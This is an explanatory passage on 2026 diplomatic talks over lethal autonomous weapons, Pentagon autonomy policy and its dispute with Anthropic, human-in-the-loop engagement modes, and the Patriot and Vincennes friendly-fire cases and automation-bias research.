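In August the chair had circulated suggestions that changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". A new second sentence said that human beings exercise this control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with the law. The suggestions also replaced the adjective "context-appropriate" with a paragraph on what people should consider, including the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon system as a whole.

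Israel welcomed the reversal. Delegates debated it on the afternoon of 1 September, and the United Nations transcript records Israel's argument that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, suggests that someone continuously controls the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its operating parameters, planning the mission and deciding whether to activate the system.

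The United Kingdom supported the new order for a different reason. It considered human mechanisms only some of the many through which states control their armed forces and equipment. In its view, the judgement that the law requires, for example about expected civilian harm, has to stay human, and control measures give effect to that judgement. It also warned against concentrating on a single point in a weapon's life. This account is very broad, since almost any well-run procurement and training system contributes to control. It still excludes any measure that does not carry out someone's judgement about the expected effects of an attack.

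Pakistan thought the new order could be misread. If only "judgement" is described as human, control might be something a machine exercises over itself, whereas people always limit the area and duration and set the target profile. It also thought judgement should come first, because people have to judge what the law requires before they can put that judgement into effect. Norway, which called even "human judgement and control" a major concession, was very sceptical of the reversal but willing to consider it as part of a package. Greece accepted it because the next sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control, which seems a fair answer to Pakistan's first objection.

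The proviso in that sentence mattered more. Pakistan read it to mean that the requirement is met once a commander has determined in good faith that the use will comply, regardless of her ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway agreed that a determination before activation can sometimes be enough. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, and people may have to reassess when circumstances change. Israel objected that the same words might require a human determination for each use, which it said IHL does not demand, and it wanted the text to keep to the legal outcome. Sari's argument that nobody can finish verifying a target at activation makes Israel's position harder to defend for weapons that search for their targets.

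According to Pakistan, the United States proposed that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who prepares an attack diligently but launches a weapon that nobody can stop has taken care without keeping the capacity to act.

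### Air defence in seconds

Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation of the system. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy and be impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability or capacity to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because under the law a decision is judged by what the attacker could expect, and perfect prediction is not required.

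Norway supported a version of the Irish wording but did not read it as requiring constant direct control. In Norway's reading, if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain point, that person must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. The ICRC moved further towards Singapore's position, telling the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It said people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC presented this as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard.

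A ship's crew can meet that requirement without acting in the last twenty seconds. They can check that no airliners are near, restrict the gun to a sector of sky and to objects that fly like missiles, and switch it on only while an attack is likely. Singapore's example therefore rules out requiring a live human veto over every shot, but not requiring human control over effects.

"Throughout the operation" is also ambiguous, which seems to explain some of the disagreement. It could refer to a single engagement, which takes seconds, or to the whole time the gun stands ready, which may be hours. Nobody can exercise judgement during an engagement, but an officer can in the hours around it, for example by turning the gun off after noticing that a ferry has left port. Norway's reply fits this distinction, though its delegate didn't put it that way.

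Before the report was final, Türkiye recorded an understanding similar to Singapore's. It stated that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard beyond IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### The measures, one by one

The measures' paragraph number changed as the chair added and removed paragraphs. They were in paragraph 36 of the July draft report, paragraph 38 of the chair's suggestions, paragraph 37 of the 3 September revision and, judging by the number Türkiye used on 4 September, paragraph 36 again. Delegates argued more about whether states would have to take the measures than about their content.

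The ICRC held that all the measures are required for every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. It considered the draft already very lenient because it set no maximum area or number of hours. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel wanted the text to say that control "can include, where appropriate" these measures. Bangladesh complained that words such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. Norway thought the chair's opening line for the list made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which it considered quite clever. Pakistan would have preferred obligations but could accept this wording. The line is clever diplomacy, but an officer writing rules for a border battery would still not know whether he may leave a measure out.

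Two documents help readers follow the list between December and September. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the July draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is a statement to the group on 1 September.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
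| Chain of command | Responsible chain of command and control; a human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | The chair split the measure in two on 3 September; the adopted text omits ethics |
| Types of target | One of the limits on scale; use only against military objects | Type of target stayed on the list; the July draft no longer restricted use to military objects |
| Duration and area | Limits on both, plus a defined perimeter | Limits on both were still in the chair's wording on 1 September |
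| Number of engagements | A limit on how many the system may undertake autonomously | In the July draft, but not in the chair's August suggestions |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | The chair changed the test to "material" changes |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | The July draft kept the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |

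Nigeria, Norway, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the limit on the number of engagements restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it, but argued that capping how many engagements a weapon can carry out before someone must reauthorise it is a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. A battery with permission to fire for six hours might engage anywhere from three vehicles to three hundred. With a cap of five, an officer must reassess the situation after the fifth engagement. Neither the chair's later presentation of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts mentions this limit.

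Israel objected to the rule on changes to the mission. It argued that a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people set earlier, and it wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Türkiye later recorded that it understood the measure to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised, including self-protection and navigation. That reading is reasonable for a drone that changes its route around a storm, but harder to accept if "self-protection" includes firing at whatever threatens the drone.

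### What was cut

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It says the text lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that "international law" was narrowed to IHL alone. This list of changes is broadly right, but the drafts and the session record qualify it in several places.

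The December draft omitted the terms "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". The July draft restored them, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, Pakistan argued that people can judge a weapon's anticipated effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement means little unless the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. It added that nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate a strike effectively unless the system is traceable and explainable. Russia answered that the terms had no clear shared meaning and that it did not know how states would apply them. It offered to help define them but would not accept their inclusion without definitions.

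Russia had a point about definitions, though the group could have written some after years of discussion. When presenting the adopted report, the chair mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requirement implies some predictability, because nobody can understand the anticipated effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. It implies traceability much less directly, because an investigator who wants to know why a battery fired at a farm lorry needs a record of what its software did, not just a general understanding of the weapon.

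Human Rights Watch's summary is slightly too strong on international law. The United States had proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and the chair used almost the same words to describe the adopted text. Norway understood the American phrase to include human rights law as far as it applies in armed conflict. The narrower wording still matters at a border, where armed guards deal with smugglers and migrants in peacetime. The ICRC warns that states might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

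Israel had asked for the removal of the reference to ethics, which had been part of the chain-of-command measure. The December draft ended its list of prohibitions and measures with an instruction to take them into account in "design, development, and use". Russia called the later version of that paragraph superfluous because a separate paragraph already dealt with legal reviews of new weapons. The adopted report retains those reviews and measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so it still covers the period before a weapon is used.

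Human Rights Watch's list omits one substantial deletion. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further.

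The United States also objected to the ban on using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but it found the paragraph unclear and thought it duplicated the general duty to obey the law of armed conflict. It did not want a new prohibition. If the paragraph only restates the law, as the ICRC also maintains, it is hard to see what harm it would do. Supporters roughly hoped that a separate prohibition would acquire a meaning of its own, and the United States presumably feared that it would.

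### The vote and the new mandate

The Dutch foreign minister announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus on a text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but they had not agreed on its purpose. Türkiye joined on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

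The same division appeared on 8 September, when the chair presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. He passed on recommendations that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL and said states should decide its specific forms and methods themselves. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied, in effect, that more discussion would not settle the issues left open in the last week, and it called for a mandate to negotiate. It also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

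Support for negotiations had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 supporting states in August, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the CCW's membership. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, said 163 states called in the resolution for negotiations on an instrument.

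The Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

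Any protocol the experts recommend will still need consensus, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States were among the countries opposing new binding rules.

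## Semi-automatic, supervised and fully automatic engagement

Some weapons in service wait for a person's permission before they fire, others fire unless a person objects, and a few fire without permission or a chance to object. Officers and engineers describe the difference by where the person sits in relation to the "loop", the repeated sequence from detecting a target to checking whether the shot worked. In Geneva, Singapore objected to any rule that would keep a person in constant control of a gun firing at incoming missiles.

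Suppose a border gun has picked up an armoured carrier.

- In semi-automatic engagement, the machine finds and proposes targets, and fires only at those a human has selected. The human is "in the loop". The carrier appears on an officer's screen, and the gun waits.
- In supervised engagement, the machine selects and fires unless a watching human stops it. The human is "on the loop". The officer sees that the gun is about to fire and has a stop button.
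- In fully automatic engagement, the machine selects and fires with no human able to intervene in time. The human is "out of the loop". The officer may first learn about the carrier from the noise.

If the officer faints, the semi-automatic gun does not fire, but the supervised and fully automatic guns do. If she sees that the supposed carrier is an ambulance, she can stop the supervised gun but not the fully automatic one. Semi-automatic and supervised engagement therefore differ in whether the officer must act to fire the gun or to stop it. Engagement is supervised rather than fully automatic only if she has time to intervene, and that time can run short without anyone changing a setting.

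### The Pentagon's three classes

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) revises Directive 3000.09 of 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the directive's classes of weapon system to the human's place in the loop.

| Mode | Human's place | Class in the directive | If the operator does nothing |
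|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No shot |
| Supervised | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon fires |
| Fully automatic | Out of the loop | Autonomous, with no means of supervision | The weapon fires |

The match isn't exact, because the directive classes supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. An American official who talks about an "autonomous weapon" may therefore mean one that a human operator is monitoring and can stop.

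The directive's test for supervision is also looser than a power to veto an attack before it starts. Operators must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. A gun that destroys one farm lorry before its operator can intervene, then stops on command, might pass if the department can accept the loss of one lorry.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The class includes missiles that lock on only after launch. Crews using these rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on. If a second ship comes into the seeker's view at the wrong moment, the missile may hit it, but the weapon still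 counts as semi-autonomous.

Weapons in every class must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this doesn't require a human in the loop.

### The senior review and its exemptions

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have said it does. Some of these weapons must pass a special review before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

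The first round mostly covers design and plans. The officials verify that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. Before fielding, they look for demonstrated results, including tests against realistic enemy action and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon in both rounds. The review starts again if there is a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

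Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or crewed platforms, by engaging materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great numbers to handle one at a time;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel;
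- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

A fully automatic weapon that kills therefore needs the review unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it for urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and legal review, and commanders may not use them outside the exempt roles without further approval. The directive does not cover mines.

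The exemption for defence has grown since 2012, when the Department of Defense confined it to the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms, and ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text added "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects. A supervised gun on a hill several kilometres from a staffed border post could now be exempt while it shoots down drones heading for the post. The exemption would be much harder to claim for a gun that guards an empty stretch of frontier against tanks, since there is no installation there to defend.

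The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles was also new. Breaking Defense quoted the analyst Kallenborn as saying it made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had disappeared before "operator". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch's request for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers matters more. Congress has required an annual report on approvals and deployments through 2029, but that mainly helps the committees that receive it.

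Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, infers from the directive that the United States doesn't currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has not said so directly, and it reportedly has projects that could produce such weapons, including one for armed autonomous jet skis.

### The 2026 rewrite and the quarrel with Anthropic

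In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the January 2023 text as the department's policy. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July but was due by 3 September, so the 2023 classes and exemptions may have changed since. By law, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

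The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Read literally, this definition would count against a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, although the memorandum sets no rule for modes of engagement. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what Hegseth would do to reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement.

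A public fight over fully autonomous weapons had come first. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth told the department on 9 January to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. It was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies, but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them.

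On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed in two courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and the federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service treats the second ruling as undoing the first, though the rulings concerned separate filings.

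The public record did not show any frontier model working inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about future uses and who should decide on them. The White House sided with the department in June. Its memorandum requires that no company be able to block the use of, or disable, an AI system that troops depend on for their missions.

Anthropic's refusal was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The company says the department uses Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. If a model helps draw up a list of targets and an officer approves each one, the engagement is semi-automatic, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover it.

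### The modes on a ship, in a control van and near Gaza

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects radars to missiles. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings. In manual mode, the crew carry out most of the steps themselves. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the work, but neither fires without a person's command. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at anything that matches a "doctrine statement", a rule the crew have prepared about factors such as a track's speed, height and direction. A fire-inhibit switch blocks every launch until someone turns it.

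Patriot, a truck-mounted air-defence missile system, has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator in the control van orders each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew intervenes. Crews have more reason to choose automatic mode against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because missiles leave less time to decide and no pilot is at risk. But a wrong classification can be fatal, as when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

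Phalanx, the Navy's last-resort defensive gun, is a supervised weapon when its crew switches it to automatic mode. Newer versions also have a thermal camera that lets sailors identify a boat or slow aircraft before firing, so the same gun can be in a different mode for each kind of target.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. In 2012 Human Rights Watch described an operator who had to decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. By that description, Iron Dome is semi-automatic, though others have described automatic operation too.

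| System | Who sets the criteria | Who may fire or stop a shot | Time available at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The captain and crew, in doctrine statements | The watch team orders each shot in three modes and can only stop shots in Auto-Special | About 80 seconds for a missile that appears 25 km away at 300 metres a second; under 30 seconds at three times that speed |
| Patriot | Software designers and air-defence commanders | The crew in the control van order each shot or, in automatic mode, intervene | 40 seconds for a ballistic missile that covers 60 km at 1,500 metres a second |
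| Phalanx | Engineers, within limits the ship's crew set | The crew can hold fire | 20 seconds for a missile's last 6 km at 300 metres a second |
| Iron Dome | Officers who decide which areas to protect | The operator gives the command | About 15 seconds of warning in the towns nearest Gaza |

Apart from the Israeli warning time, these figures are distance divided by speed for typical threats. They are upper limits on the time available to decide, because the interceptor needs part of that time to reach its target. The Iron Dome operator, who must approve a launch, may have less time to think than an Aegis officer whose formal authority is limited to vetoing one.

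### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped found ICRAC, wanted a scale that would show how much deliberation a person could put into an attack. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), he adapted earlier work on how people supervise machines into five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
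3. Software selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Semi-automatic engagement covers levels 2 and 3, supervised engagement is level 4, and fully automatic engagement is level 5. Sharkey thought level 2, where a person chooses from several targets, could be acceptable if the person had enough time and information to deliberate and could reject every option. He rejected level 3, where the person only approves a target the machine has selected, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. An officer needs some reason to pick one of three vehicles but can approve a single recommendation out of habit.

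This distinction is useful, and the Pentagon's classes don't make it, but it depends on how the officer uses the menu. If the software ranks the three vehicles and she always picks the top one, level 2 is in practice the same as level 3. The levels also don't specify where the weapon can fire or for how long. Sharkey treated guns that intercept missiles and shells as a separate kind of system, so his objection to level 4 was not simply a demand to scrap Phalanx.

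### Cases that fall between the modes

The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security. In principle, a changed setting or a new order could move the drone from semi-automatic to supervised engagement within minutes.

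The Department of Defense judges such weapons by their most autonomous intended mode, so a weapon with both kinds of mode needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. Testers must characterise the weapon in each new or revised "operating state", and may have to retest the whole system if engineers change how it moves between states. This is a sensible rule for buying weapons, but an investigator needs a log to establish which mode a gun was in at a given time.

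Approving a group of targets raises a different problem. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as one. The chair's reading in Geneva is nearly the same. Just Security tests it with the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

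The answer should probably depend on whether anyone has kept track of the tanks. If a surveillance drone has followed each of them since the commander gave her approval, they are still the tanks she selected, even if they have moved. If the swarm has to search the woods for anything that looks like the same model, it is choosing targets from a category, and the engagement is no longer semi-automatic. The commander wouldn't notice the change from her headquarters, because her single order still stands. A careful designer would make the drones break off or request approval again when they lose track of the tanks, in line with the directive's rule for weapons that cannot finish an engagement as intended.

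Loitering munitions can move between modes too. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target after losing the data link, but this was semi-automatic because a pilot had already picked the target. Just Security considers Harpy, the radar-seeking munition described earlier, arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. An engagement is supervised while an operator can see what a munition has found and call it off, but it becomes fully automatic if the enemy jams the link mid-flight, even though no one on the launching side decided that it should.

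Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described how the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was used in Libya against retreating forces and supply convoys, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the whole strike mission. The drone's airframe and wreckage are consistent with both accounts.

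The simplest case, and probably the most common, is one where the time to veto is too short to use. Suppose a border gun gives ten seconds' warning before it fires. The officer needs four seconds to find the track on her screen, six to check it against a list of friendly vehicles and two to decide and press the button, so she is two seconds too late to stop it. Although the gun is described as supervised in its manual, it is fully automatic under the definitions above. With sixty seconds' warning the same gun would be supervised, but if ten tracks appeared at once she would have only six seconds for each.

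The directive sets no minimum time for operators to respond. The mode of engagement therefore depends on the situation, including the target's speed, the number of targets and the number of people monitoring the system, so a manufacturer can't guarantee it.

### Two border posts

Two hypothetical posts guard the same frontier. At the first, software monitors 40 kilometres of border and proposes a target every minute, and an officer approves or rejects each one after seeing only the software's label and a blurred image. At the second, a gun fires by itself within the limits described earlier (tracked armoured vehicles only, a fenced and empty strip, six hours at a time). It stops after five engagements, and an officer watches with a stop button.

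The first post is semi-automatic and the second is supervised, so the first gives the human the stronger formal position. Sharkey would put the first post one level higher. In the United States, it would also be exempt from the senior review that the second would probably need. But if control means being able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapons do, the second officer seems to have more control. She knows roughly what the gun can hit and how much damage it can do before someone has to reconsider. The first officer has to make a decision every minute with very little information to base it on.

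*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The software at the first post might then face a review, even though the guns there never fire without permission. That would correct the classification, but the officer would still need better information and more time.

The label is still useful, mainly for predicting what happens when something breaks. If the cable to the first post is cut, no gun fires, but if the second officer's stop button fails, her gun keeps firing until it reaches one of its limits. It therefore matters a great deal that someone set those limits beforehand.

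## What a human supervisor can do in the time available

An officer's approval is a real decision if she would probably have refused had the machine been wrong. The same test applies when she has a veto and chooses not to use it. To meet it, she needs time, some evidence other than the machine's own label, and real freedom to refuse. Time gets the most attention because it is the easiest to measure. But in the best-documented cases of crews shooting down the wrong aircraft, the crews had about a minute or more, and good evidence was often missing or unused.

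### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's radar had marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot's operators sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the system's criteria for a hostile missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired.

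The system already counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the query was not an independent check. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The fault therefore helped produce the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it. The board of inquiry also found the criteria too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was in the sky.

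The board noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be right, because the procedures left the crew very little to decide.

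On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary didn't explain how. That summary took more than 20 months to appear, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Two batteries with similar radars and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring to a commander than it would normally seem.

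The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both cases. It judged Patriot a substantial success against enemy missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, with some 60 Patriot units monitoring the airspace. This created potentially millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so even a tiny error rate could result in a death.

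The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. It recommended more operator oversight and control, but operators may not have had the skills to exercise it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had atrophied.

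### The Vincennes in 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, from an airfield at Bandar Abbas that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser hit the airliner with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its own data, so he could compare that data with what the crew believed.

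Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code throughout the flight. But an operator using separate identification equipment briefly picked up a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left the equipment querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, someone labelled the track an F-14 on the large screens, and key members of the air-defence team became convinced that it was one. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

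Shortly before the launch, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Rogers's large screens couldn't display altitude in real time. A Navy medical team suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" had played a part: once the petty officer was sure he was watching an attack, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit.

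General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put the time from detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, while also directing the gun battle. Crist thought the captain had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had announced that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he held off, and the first missile left when the airliner was about ten miles away.

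The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and hadn't answered warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Crowe's argument is a fair defence of Rogers, who had to act on what he believed. It is less relevant to control, because the correct altitude was on several consoles and nobody told the captain in time.

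*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, gives another explanation. It says Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got an accurate answer about the jet, which was descending. Fogarty had ruled out a related mix-up on the data link between ships, but his timeline shows an operator briefly calling up the old number for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. If Cox is right, the captain asked a sensible question but was misled because the airliner's track number had changed.

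The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the flight. According to Cox, her captain correctly judged it to be an airliner but didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. The Vincennes's data actually supported his assessment.

The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado believed a wrong label from their system. The crew of the Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, had accurate data but believed each other instead. Telling operators to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot crew, but it could easily have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to believe their data.

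### What the experiments measured

Believing the wrong label was a case of automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good evidence for relying on it. The official record doesn't support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which uses the Vincennes as an example of aversion and says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew mostly overlooked Aegis's data, rather than weighing the machine's verdict and overruling it.

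An experiment can separate relying on an algorithm too much from relying on it too little more cleanly, because the researchers know the right answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was. Participants relied on the algorithm too much if they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on its advice, and too little if they kept a wrong answer despite its good advice.

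People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected reliance. The study compared people with different backgrounds rather than following the same people as they learned more, so it didn't test whether a short course on AI would make an operator more dangerous.

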